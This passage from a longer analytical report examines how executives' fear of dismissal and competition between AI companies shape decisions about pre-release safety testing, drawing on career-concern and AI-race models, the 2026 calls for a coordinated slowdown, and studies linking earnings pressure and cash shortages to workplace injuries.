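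The executive can allow another week of testing. The delay lowers measured performance by *d* = 0.1 standard deviations, and the testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by *a* = 0.02, or two percentage points. If an accident happens, it comes to light during the executive's tenure with probability *q* = 0.5, in which case the executive loses the job.

Testing reduces the chance of passing the review by about *d* × φ(*m*). It also reduces the chance of losing the job over an accident by *q* × *a*, but this benefits the executive only if the review goes well. If the chance of an accident is small to begin with, an executive who cares only about keeping the job will test for another week when

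Φ(*m*) × *q* × *a* > *d* × φ(*m*)

| Executive's position | *m* | Chance of passing the review | Gain from testing | Cost of testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 2 | 97.7% | 0.0098 | 0.0054 | Test |
| On the threshold | 0 | 50% | 0.005 | 0.040 | Release |
| Almost certain to fail | −2 | 2.3% | 0.0002 | 0.0054 | Release |
| On the threshold, with *a* = 0.10 and *q* = 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.040 | Test |

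An executive whose job is secure accepts a week's delay for safety because it hardly affects their review, while an accident could end a career that is otherwise going well. When the review could go either way, even a small delay matters a great deal. An executive who is almost certain to fail the review has little to lose from the delay but even less to gain from preventing an accident, because they will probably lose the job anyway.

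If losing the job would cost $50 million, as in the earlier example, the comfortable executive gains an expected $220,000 by testing for another week. The same week costs the executive on the threshold about $1.7 million, and the one who is almost certain to fail about $260,000. The personal incentive to skip the week is therefore strongest for an executive whose future is in real doubt. Someone who has mostly given up on keeping the job has less reason to cut corners this way, and might decide on other grounds.

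With the first set of inputs, the executive switches from testing to releasing when the chance of failing the review rises above about 4.5 per cent. Jenter and Lewellen's yearly rates fall on either side of that threshold, at 2.8 per cent for recorded forced turnover and up to 6.4 per cent for departures caused by poor results. The inputs are invented, so the comparison means little, but it shows that the average executive's choice could depend on which measure of dismissals is right.

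In the last row of the table, testing is much better at preventing the danger, which would certainly come to light while the executive was still in the job. Even the executive on the threshold tests in this case. With these inputs, an executive would test as long as the chance of failing the review was below about 62 per cent.

Timing can also reverse the decision in the other direction. For the once-in-a-century accident described earlier, *q* would be about 0.05 for a manager who stays five years. The comfortable executive's gain from testing then falls from 0.0098 to 0.00098, well below the cost of 0.0054, so even this executive releases without testing. At *m* = 2, testing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 28 per cent chance that the accident would become known during the executive's tenure.

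What the board can see affects *d*. If directors understood exactly what the testing had achieved, they might not count the delay as poor performance. Partial understanding would not be enough for the executive on the threshold, because with *a* and *q* at their original values, the penalty for a week's delay would have to fall to an eighth of its original size before testing became worthwhile.

An executive with an insecure job can be dismissed for launching late, which encourages haste, or after an accident, which encourages care. If the board punished only accidents, *d* would be zero and the executive would always test. If it punished only delay, the gain from testing would be zero and the executive would always release. An executive whom nobody could remove would have no career reason to do either. Protecting an executive from dismissal could therefore make the company less careful if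 it removed the punishment for accidents as well as for delay.

### Visible and invisible safety work

Executives may also spend too much on safety work that outsiders notice. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment…*, find that managers with short-term goals invest too little when investors cannot see the amount invested, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

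An AI company's safety work probably includes some that outsiders can see and some that they can't. They can count the people on a safety team or the pages of a published safety report, but can't easily judge whether either made the model safer. An insecure executive might therefore expand the team and lengthen the report while cutting the last rounds of red-teaming, because outsiders wouldn't notice the cut. If so, total spending on safety would be a poor guide to the safety margin. This is an inference from Bebchuk and Stole's general model of investment, which did not address safety.

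Some safety work produces news that an executive may not want before a review. *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) surveys research on how managers protect their reputations, including by bringing forward good news and putting off bad news. A test for dangerous capabilities seldom produces good news that customers care about, since the best result is to find nothing, and a bad result can delay the launch. An executive who faces a review next month therefore has a reason to put off the test until afterward, even if it would take only a day.

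### Why a worried executive might play safe

Much of the research on career concerns predicts that managers will be too cautious. In the second half of his paper, Holmstrom considers managers who choose whether to propose an investment. They look talented if the investment succeeds and untalented if it fails.

Suppose a manager has an even chance of being talented, and that a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time under a talented manager and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. Success would raise the estimated chance that the manager is talented from 50 to 67 per cent, and failure would lower it to 25 per cent. The project has a 60 per cent chance of success overall, so the average estimate is still 50 per cent. The project therefore puts the manager's reputation at risk without improving it on average. A manager who dislikes risk would prefer to say that no good project was available.

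Holmstrom's result becomes more extreme if managers cannot prove how good a project is. Even a manager who doesn't mind risk then avoids barely worthwhile projects, because a failure would damage their reputation. Employers come to expect better projects from managers who do invest, which makes failure look even worse. In his example, this continues until nobody invests.

The argument that fear of dismissal would delay AI releases assumes that doing nothing leaves a manager's reputation unchanged. In the model, a manager can quietly decline to invest, and employers learn nothing from it. But customers waiting for an AI model will notice if an executive doesn't launch it. If directors treat a missed launch as a failure, delay also damages the executive's reputation, and the argument no longer holds. It may still apply to a project that nobody outside the company expects, such as an unannounced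 AI model with unfamiliar risks.

Other models also predict caution. In *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) find that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects, which suits lenders better than shareholders who want to take more risk. Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach used data from public companies to calibrate a model of a risk-averse manager, and found that managers paid in shares prefer safe projects to risky ones.

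"Safe" in this research means that the financial result is fairly predictable, not that the product is harmless. Releasing a slightly improved version of last year's model may be safe in this sense, even if the company has barely tested it for rare dangers. Spending an extra month on tests that could uncover an expensive problem may be financially risky. So a manager who wants predictable results might choose a modest model and a short safety margin.

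An executive can also protect their reputation by doing what everyone else does. In *Herd behavior and investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explain why this could be sensible even for someone who privately thinks the others are wrong. In their model, capable managers tend to receive the same information, even when it is misleading, while incapable managers receive random noise. Employers therefore see agreement as a sign of ability, and they judge a manager more harshly for failing alone than for failing along with everyone else, which may have been bad luck.

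Jeffrey Zwiebel's "Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation" (1995) gives a different reason for following the industry. Employers can judge a manager more accurately when they can compare the results with those of others who made the same choice. If a manager tries something unusual, luck has more influence on the employer's judgment. An average manager who would probably keep the job may therefore avoid even a better method. Very able managers can take the risk, and very weak ones may prefer it because an accurate comparison would get them dismissed.

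Both models predict that insecure executives at AI companies will stay close to the industry's usual safety margin. If other companies test for two weeks, an executive who asks for six weeks or allows none will stand out, and the one who allows none would have no defence after an accident. Fear of dismissal could therefore push a careless company up to the usual standard while discouraging anyone from exceeding it. Whether this is good for the public depends on how the standard compares with what safety requires.

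### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is about to lose office has less reason to do what other leaders do. In "Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection" (1994), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke considered a leader who expects to lose office if a war ends badly. Continuing to fight might bring a victory that saves the leader's career, or a worse defeat that costs the leader no more than the office they already expected to lose. The country bears the additional losses, so the leader may fight on even when peace would be better for the country.

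The executive in the worked example who was almost certain to fail is in a similar position. Suppose this executive could rush out a model with unproven abilities, which could be a great success or a great embarrassment. Expected performance stays the same, but the standard deviation doubles, so expected performance is now one standard deviation below the threshold instead of two. The chance of passing the review rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. Even if the release brought a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would certainly lead to dismissal, the executive's chance of keeping the job would still be about 14 per cent.

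The same gamble would hurt the comfortable executive. Doubling the standard deviation would cut the chance of passing from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent, even before counting the risk of an accident. For an executive whose expected result is exactly on the threshold, the wider spread alone doesn't change the chance of passing, because it raises the chances of doing very well and very badly equally.

The two calculations suggest that the danger depends on how likely the executive is to lose the job. An executive whose job is in real doubt has the strongest reason to skip occasional weeks of testing. One who is almost certain to lose it gains much more from a risky release than from saving a week. With $50 million at stake, the release is worth an expected $6.8 million to that executive before allowing for an accident, compared with about $260,000 from skipping a week of testing.

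An executive who wants to gamble on a reckless launch may not be able to. Directors who expect to dismiss a chief executive may watch more closely, and staff may refuse to help. If the board acts quickly, the executive may have no time to release anything. The danger is greatest when an executive keeps the power to decide long after everyone knows they are failing.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

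Most of these models center on hidden choices. This fits AI companies well, since outsiders can see a launch date far more easily than a safety margin.

The models usually assume that the executive is judged by a board or a stock market that cares about the company's value, an assumption that often fits AI companies badly. The mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic may value caution for its own sake, and directors who shared that view might think better of a chief executive for a careful delay. In the worked example, *d* would then be negative, and even an executive on the threshold would have two reasons to test. Whether directors would react this way is unknown. For a controlling founder such as Mark Zuckerberg, the review threshold hardly exists, so the example is little help in predicting what he would do.

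Heads of AI divisions are closer to the managers in the models because a boss can dismiss them and, if they are new, they may still have to prove their ability. But the boss works at the same company and, unlike outside investors, can ask what the safety team found. How strongly career concerns affect a division head may depend on whether the boss asks.

The models also tend to assume that managers care about future pay, but a founder who is already rich may care more about keeping influence over AI. On the other hand, a well-known AI researcher who could quickly raise money for a new company has less to fear from dismissal than the average chief executive. In the worked example, how much the executive would lose changes the strength of the career incentive but not its direction, so it mainly affects how easily the executive's other motives can outweigh that incentive.

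The executive in the example also knows how much a week of testing reduces the risk. Real executives have to guess, and Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. If the comfortable executive believed the week would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point instead of two, the gain would fall to 0.0049, below the cost of 0.0054. The executive would then release the model despite having a secure job.

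The most important difference from Stein's and Laux's models may be that the benefits of safety work often never become visible. In those models, a neglected investment eventually lowers profit and a good one raises it, so a manager who can wait long enough may get the credit. When testing prevents an accident, the board sees only that no accident happened, which would probably have been the outcome without testing too. In the worked example, where a week of testing lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, 98 out of 100 executives who allowed it would have seen the same outcome if they had refused, and waiting longer would not show the board which two had prevented an accident.

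## How competition between companies changes the calculation

The executive in the worked example faced a review with a fixed threshold. At an AI company the threshold can change, because directors also see what rivals have released. Most models of the AI race don't include the executive and represent each company as a single decision-maker that chooses between speed and safety. They are a useful starting point because they show how much companies might rush even if no executive feared losing their job.

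### Races between companies

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing.

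Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back only if the leader's safety level is no higher than

*s* = Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the runner-up considers losing as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

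Adding teams can also reduce safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is the range of possible capabilities and *e* is enmity. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams take every precaution but four teams take only half. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the danger, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see that a small cut in safety could win the race.

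*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many.

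To see how strong the pressure might be, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For *N* companies acting separately, the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects the customers and profits that a head start takes from rivals. If one rule binds every company, no company gains a head start and the answer falls to *r*.

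With three companies, Gan's figures are 8.3 per cent a month for a race and 0.25 per cent for a common rule. The dangerous period would last 18 months in a race and 69 under a common rule. Gan assumed the racing speed and then chose the strength of the contest to match it, so the calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies race that fast, and the figures are not forecasts.

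Competition can also increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, firms that build products on a shared AI model spend more on safety, partly to win customers from each other. By Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products could collect about 50 per cent more safety data than would maximise their joint profits. Tsoy considers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. The supplier of the shared AI model may still underinvest in safety. It has no competitors in the main version of the analysis, which therefore doesn't cover a race between several developers.

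In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety among developers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, but race models do leave out competition for staff. The effect is probably strongest for practices that job applicants can see, and they can't see many of the tests done before a release.

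### Replacing the company with an executive

An executive may mind losing the race more than the company's owners do. Suppose, in Armstrong's model, that the runner-up's owners have an enmity of 0.5, but its chief executive expects to be dismissed if the leader wins and so behaves as if enmity were 0.75. With a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The leader may therefore have to reduce safety even if its own chief executive's job is secure. This extension is not in the original paper, but it suggests that protecting one company's executive from dismissal achieves little if a close rival's executive still fears it.

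Directors have a good reason to compare executives with rivals. Bengt Holmström's "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) showed that when managers face the same conditions, comparing them helps remove the effect of shared luck. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*. If a chip shortage delays every AI company, a late launch is poor evidence against any one chief executive. Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy's "Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers" (1990) found that, other things being equal, chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs when their own company did well and less likely when the industry or the market did well. Later studies, including Jenter and Kanaan's, disagree about how fully boards allow for the industry's results.

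In its simplest form, the comparison is

measured performance = own result − average result of rivals

A rival's early launch therefore makes an executive look worse even if nothing has changed at the executive's own company. In the worked example, the launch raises the threshold for keeping the job. This moves the comfortable executive, who had been willing to allow another week of testing, closer to the point where the review could go either way. With the example's invented inputs, raising the threshold by about a third of a standard deviation is enough to change the decision from testing to releasing. An executive who was already at the threshold may fall well below it, where a risky launch starts to look attractive.

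A board can fairly judge its executive against rival companies only if those companies made similar choices on matters the board cannot see. A rival may have launched early because it has better engineers or because it skipped the last rounds of red-teaming. Directors who can't tell which will treat the careful executive's delay as a sign of lower ability. If the rival's model later causes a serious accident, the careful executive will look better, but the board may have already finished its review.

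The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that one of them will launch first. Suppose each rival has a 20 per cent chance, independently of the others, of releasing a model during the four weeks that the safety team wants. The chance that no rival launches in that time is 80 per cent if the company has one rival, but only 33 per cent if it has five.

There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Players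 tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and especially after their opponent had just chosen it.

The researchers had originally predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that attitudes to risk would predict choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the researchers then looked for other patterns. The effect of race position narrowly reached statistical significance in one version of the full analysis and missed it in another, while the effect of the opponent's last move held up better. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is modest evidence that rivalry encourages risk-taking. It does not measure what fear of dismissal adds, because no player had a boss.

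Executives can also lose their jobs when competition forces their company to close. In "Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition" (1997), Klaus Schmidt considers a manager who can work to reduce a company's costs. If the manager fails, the company may go into liquidation. Suppose tougher competition raises the chance of liquidation after a failure from 10 to 30 per cent, and losing the job would cost the manager $5 million. The expected penalty for failing rises from $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the manager has more reason to work hard. But competition also reduces the company's profits, which can make the manager's effort less valuable to the owners and lead them to offer a smaller reward for it. Overall, tougher competition could either increase or reduce the manager's effort.

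The manager in Schmidt's model has only one kind of work to do, but an AI executive trying to keep a company alive must also decide where to put extra effort. A better product is more likely to bring in money next month than a test for rare dangers. Fear of liquidation could therefore make an executive work harder and still reduce the safety margin. The pressure should be strongest at a start-up running out of cash and weakest at a company such as Alphabet, which can survive temporarily falling behind its competitors.

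### Would a faster leader take over?

Some people argue that a leader who slows down will only be replaced by one who doesn't, so slowing down achieves nothing. Stuart Russell comes close to this *replacement argument* when he claims that investors would fire chief executives who stopped racing. A more common argument, summarised in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that if we don't build it, our rivals will.

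Unlike a rival, which already has its own staff and models, a successor must first be appointed and then takes over the same staff, model and any test results the previous leader obtained. For the replacement argument to be completely right, the board must be certain to dismiss the leader for slowing down, the successor must move faster, and the change must come soon enough to undo the delay.

None of these is guaranteed. Suppose a chief executive grants the four weeks but has a 10 per cent chance of being dismissed after two, and that a successor would then release the model at once. The safety team would still get 3.8 weeks of testing on average. Even if dismissal were certain, the team would get two weeks. If it found a serious flaw, the successor would be releasing the model despite knowing about the flaw, which might be hard to defend after an accident.

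A more persuasive version of the argument covers future releases as well as the current one. Suppose a careful leader allows two more weeks of testing per release than the likely successor would, and expects to oversee 12 more releases. Losing the job would mean 24 fewer weeks of testing in total. Taking a stand to gain two extra weeks on the current release would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of dismissal by less than about 8 percentage points. It can therefore be sensible to give way on a small matter to keep influence over larger ones.

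But this reasoning holds only if the leader is more careful than the successor would be. If the leader keeps the job by matching the successor's pace on every release, staying preserves no extra weeks of testing. A leader who never finds a release important enough to risk the job for can no longer use this argument to justify staying in the job.

Boards do not always choose a successor who wants to develop AI faster. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, although he had publicly supported slowing AI development. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, so the case does not clearly show whether it would have punished or rewarded speed. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. A board that wants a more cautious leader may therefore need the staff to accept one.

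Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safer, slower development can lead rivals to slow down too. Job insecurity can weaken this effect, because rivals have less reason to believe a promise from a chief executive who may be gone in a year and whose successor could abandon it. Gan is less hopeful about one company acting alone, and finds that rivals might slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. If one company cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

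The replacement argument is also a convenient excuse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. A chief executive who wants to launch early can similarly blame the board, and outsiders usually can't check. The excuse would be more convincing if the chief executive had asked the directors for a delay and they had refused. It is weakest for founders who control their companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

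### How a common rule could protect executives

A rule that made every company test for four weeks would remove much of the personal penalty for waiting. No rival could launch early by skipping the tests, and directors would have no reason to think less of an executive for a delay that the law required of everyone. In the worked example, those four weeks would barely reduce the executive's measured performance. They would also stop counting towards the safety margin, because they would be compulsory.

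Executives would still compete on anything the rule left open. Gan calculates that if every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, racing companies would raise the share they used to improve capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the faster race would cancel part of the benefit of the extra safety work. A rule about testing might also need a limit on speed.

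The protection also depends on how boards judge executives. If Jenter and Kanaan are right that boards blame chief executives for industry-wide slumps, a joint slowdown that hurt AI shares could make every chief executive more likely to be fired. The fall might be large, because roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. For a common rule to protect executives, directors would have to accept slower growth as well as later launches.

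A private agreement between companies would be harder to sustain. Each company would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products. Partly for these reasons, executives who want to slow down have turned to governments.

### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each argued in writing that the most advanced AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

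Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign the letter even if they thought a slowdown would be premature, because it did not ask for an immediate one. He counts 1,224 signatures and reproduces an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who also signed, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

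Signing the letter was probably not a major career risk at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies see competition as an obstacle to caution, but weaker evidence that they would risk their jobs to delay a release.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Musk's job at SpaceX is very secure, so if he feels unable to slow down alone, competition is a more likely explanation than job insecurity.

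On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the first joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which did not limit speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and predicts that it won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still help a careful executive if they gave directors better information about what a delay had achieved.

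In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits as well as testing, audits and outside evaluators, but he still opposed a complete pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that the prospects for AI legislation could improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January, although the White House might resist. The plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

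### Do the leading companies gain from such rules?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they would hold back competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei and points to his financial stake in the AI race. George Stigler argued more generally in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

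A testing rule could favour large companies even if nobody intended it to. If the required tests cost $20 million, they take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A limit on the pace of AI development could also preserve the leader's advantage by making it harder for others to catch up. With fewer strong challengers, boards at the leading companies would have less reason to replace their executives, so a rule meant to protect careful executives could also protect mediocre ones.

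The rules could still make AI safer despite this objection. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer companies reduces the danger. The same rule could therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe while leaving customers with higher prices and less choice. A company acting in its own interest might support common rules either to keep out competitors or to be more careful without falling behind.

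The details of a rule would help distinguish these motives. A company that mainly wanted to keep out competitors would favour expensive requirements for everyone, including small developers whose models pose little danger. A company that mainly wanted relief from the race would have reason to accept rules that applied only to the most powerful models, including its own. It is also harder to explain why Altman, Hassabis and Musk would support a slowdown that might preserve Anthropic's lead, although agreeing in a social media post committed them to very little.

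## Evidence from other industries on earnings pressure and safety

Outsiders can't see which safety tests an AI company skipped, but many American factories and warehouses must keep a log of serious injuries. Researchers have matched these logs to company accounts to test whether more workers get hurt when managers are trying to meet a financial target. Airlines and nuclear plants keep safety records that allow similar comparisons.

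This research measures either *earnings pressure* (the push to meet a near-term financial target) or a shortage of money. A company can face either one while its chief executive's job is secure, so the studies are only indirect evidence about job insecurity.

### Companies that just beat the forecast

Investors can react badly when a listed company's profit per share falls even slightly short of analysts' forecasts. eBay's shares fell 22 per cent when its results for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the average forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*.

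Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers get hurt more often when managers are trying to avoid missing earnings expectations. They used injury records collected between 2002 and 2011 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The sample covered 35,350 establishment-years at 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. An establishment-year is one year's record from one site, such as a factory or a distribution centre.

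The researchers sorted companies into four groups: those that beat the forecast by more than two cents a share, those that met it or beat it by up to two cents, those that just missed, and those that missed by a lot. Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher in the group that met or just beat the forecast, and about 12 per cent higher on average. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* also reports that the median site in that group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere.

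The comparison is informative because these companies had the most to gain from a small, last-minute increase in profit. A company that will beat the forecast comfortably doesn't need more profit, and one that will miss badly can't make up the difference. A company heading for a narrow miss may be able to close the gap by speeding up work or postponing a repair. If it succeeds, its profit will match the forecast or slightly exceed it. The executive on the threshold in the worked example is in this position.

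Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that only just met them. This also counts against a simpler explanation, that busy factories may have both higher profits and more accidents, whatever their managers intend. If that fully explained the pattern, the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had the most injuries.

The study can't prove that managers traded safety for profit, because nobody observed them making the decision. Companies that land just above the forecast by luck, and those that push hard and still miss, could make the effect look smaller than it is. If only half of the companies in the high-injury group had pushed their workers, and all the extra injuries happened at those companies, their increase would be 24 per cent instead of 12. The study could also overstate the effect, because managers who often just beat forecasts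 may be careless about safety all year round, and Caskey and Ozel could adjust only for measurable differences between companies.

### Faster work and smaller budgets

Caskey and Ozel found evidence for two ways that pursuing a target could hurt people. One is a heavier workload, since workers in a hurry skip time-consuming precautions and long hours leave them tired. At companies that met or just beat the forecast, a 10 per cent rise in output per employee was associated with about 1 per cent more injuries, relative to other companies. At that rate, output per employee would have to more than double to produce a 12 per cent increase in injuries, so workload, as they measured it, seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

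The other is lower spending on things such as training, supervision and maintenance. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel looked at discretionary spending per employee, a broad category that includes it. Unusual cuts in this spending were also associated with more injuries at the companies that just met their targets. The measure is crude, but the result fits Jeremy Stein's prediction that managers under pressure cut spending that investors can't identify in the accounts.

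The workload finding implies that an AI company can lose part of its safety margin without any executive deciding to cut safety. This can happen if the company keeps its safety team's whole budget but asks the team to test three models in the time it used to spend on two.

Three circumstances weakened the link between targets and injuries:

- **Unions.** Among companies that met or just beat the forecast, injury rates were about 6.4 per cent lower where unions had a large presence. Unions negotiate safety rules and limits on workload, and they can enforce them.
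- **Costlier injury claims.** Rates were 4.8 per cent lower in states where injuries add more to the premiums that employers pay for workers' compensation insurance.
- **Government contracts.** Companies that depended more on government business also had fewer injuries. Some agencies refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

In each case, somebody makes an injury costly to the company, or has the power to object, before the harm is known only through statistics. All three comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but they do not prove that unions or premiums caused it, since unionised industries differ from others in many ways.

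### What finance chiefs say they would sacrifice

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked executives directly about their motives, which injury records don't show. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, they surveyed 401 senior financial executives and interviewed others. One question described a company likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80 per cent of respondents said their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 per cent said it might change its accounting assumptions, which would have had no real economic cost.

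Executives at technology companies were more willing than others to make these sacrifices. Ninety per cent would cut discretionary spending, compared with 79 per cent elsewhere, and 72 per cent would delay a project, compared with 53 per cent. Executives at unprofitable companies were also more willing to delay projects. Those at private and listed companies gave similar answers to both questions, which suggests that executives can feel this kind of pressure without a public share price.

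The survey comes closer than the injury studies to measuring career concerns. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that meeting targets helped the management team's reputation, while only 40 per cent agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses. In interviews, most finance chiefs said that prospective employers see a missed target as a failure of management. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." In *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Rajgopal said that finance chiefs disliked the system but felt they had to go along with it or risk their jobs.

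These fears may be exaggerated, since boards openly force out only about 3 per cent of chief executives a year. But executives act on the risk they perceive, so exaggerated fears could do as much damage as justified ones.

Only about one in ten of the people approached replied to the survey, and what executives say they might do can differ from what they do. They may also find it easier to blame the stock market than to admit an interest in their bonuses. The survey had no question about safety, and the question that mentioned maintenance grouped it with research and advertising, so the answers don't show how many executives would have postponed a repair that protected workers.

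### Companies that are short of money

Some companies cut back on safety because they can't easily pay for it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used injury records from 2002 to 2009 and found that injuries rose after companies took on more debt. An increase of one standard deviation in debt relative to assets was associated with 5.6 per cent more injuries the next year, and 6.5 per cent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Both figures are larger than earlier estimates of the change in a plant's injury rate after it unionises or after OSHA inspects and penalises it.

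Debt itself might not cause the injuries. Companies with heavy machinery can borrow against it, and the machinery is also dangerous. Bad managers may both run up debts and neglect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons largely unrelated to safety: a temporary US tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries tended to fall at companies that gained cash and rise at those that lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 per cent.

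The three events affected different sets of companies, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence. This is stronger evidence of causation than the comparison of companies around a forecast. But an earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, although it had a smaller sample and counted violations instead of injuries.

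Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that safety spending is easy to cut when cash runs out, because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate to investors. This doesn't depend on anyone fearing for their job, so an AI start-up that can't pay for another month of computing time has the same problem even if its chief executive is secure.

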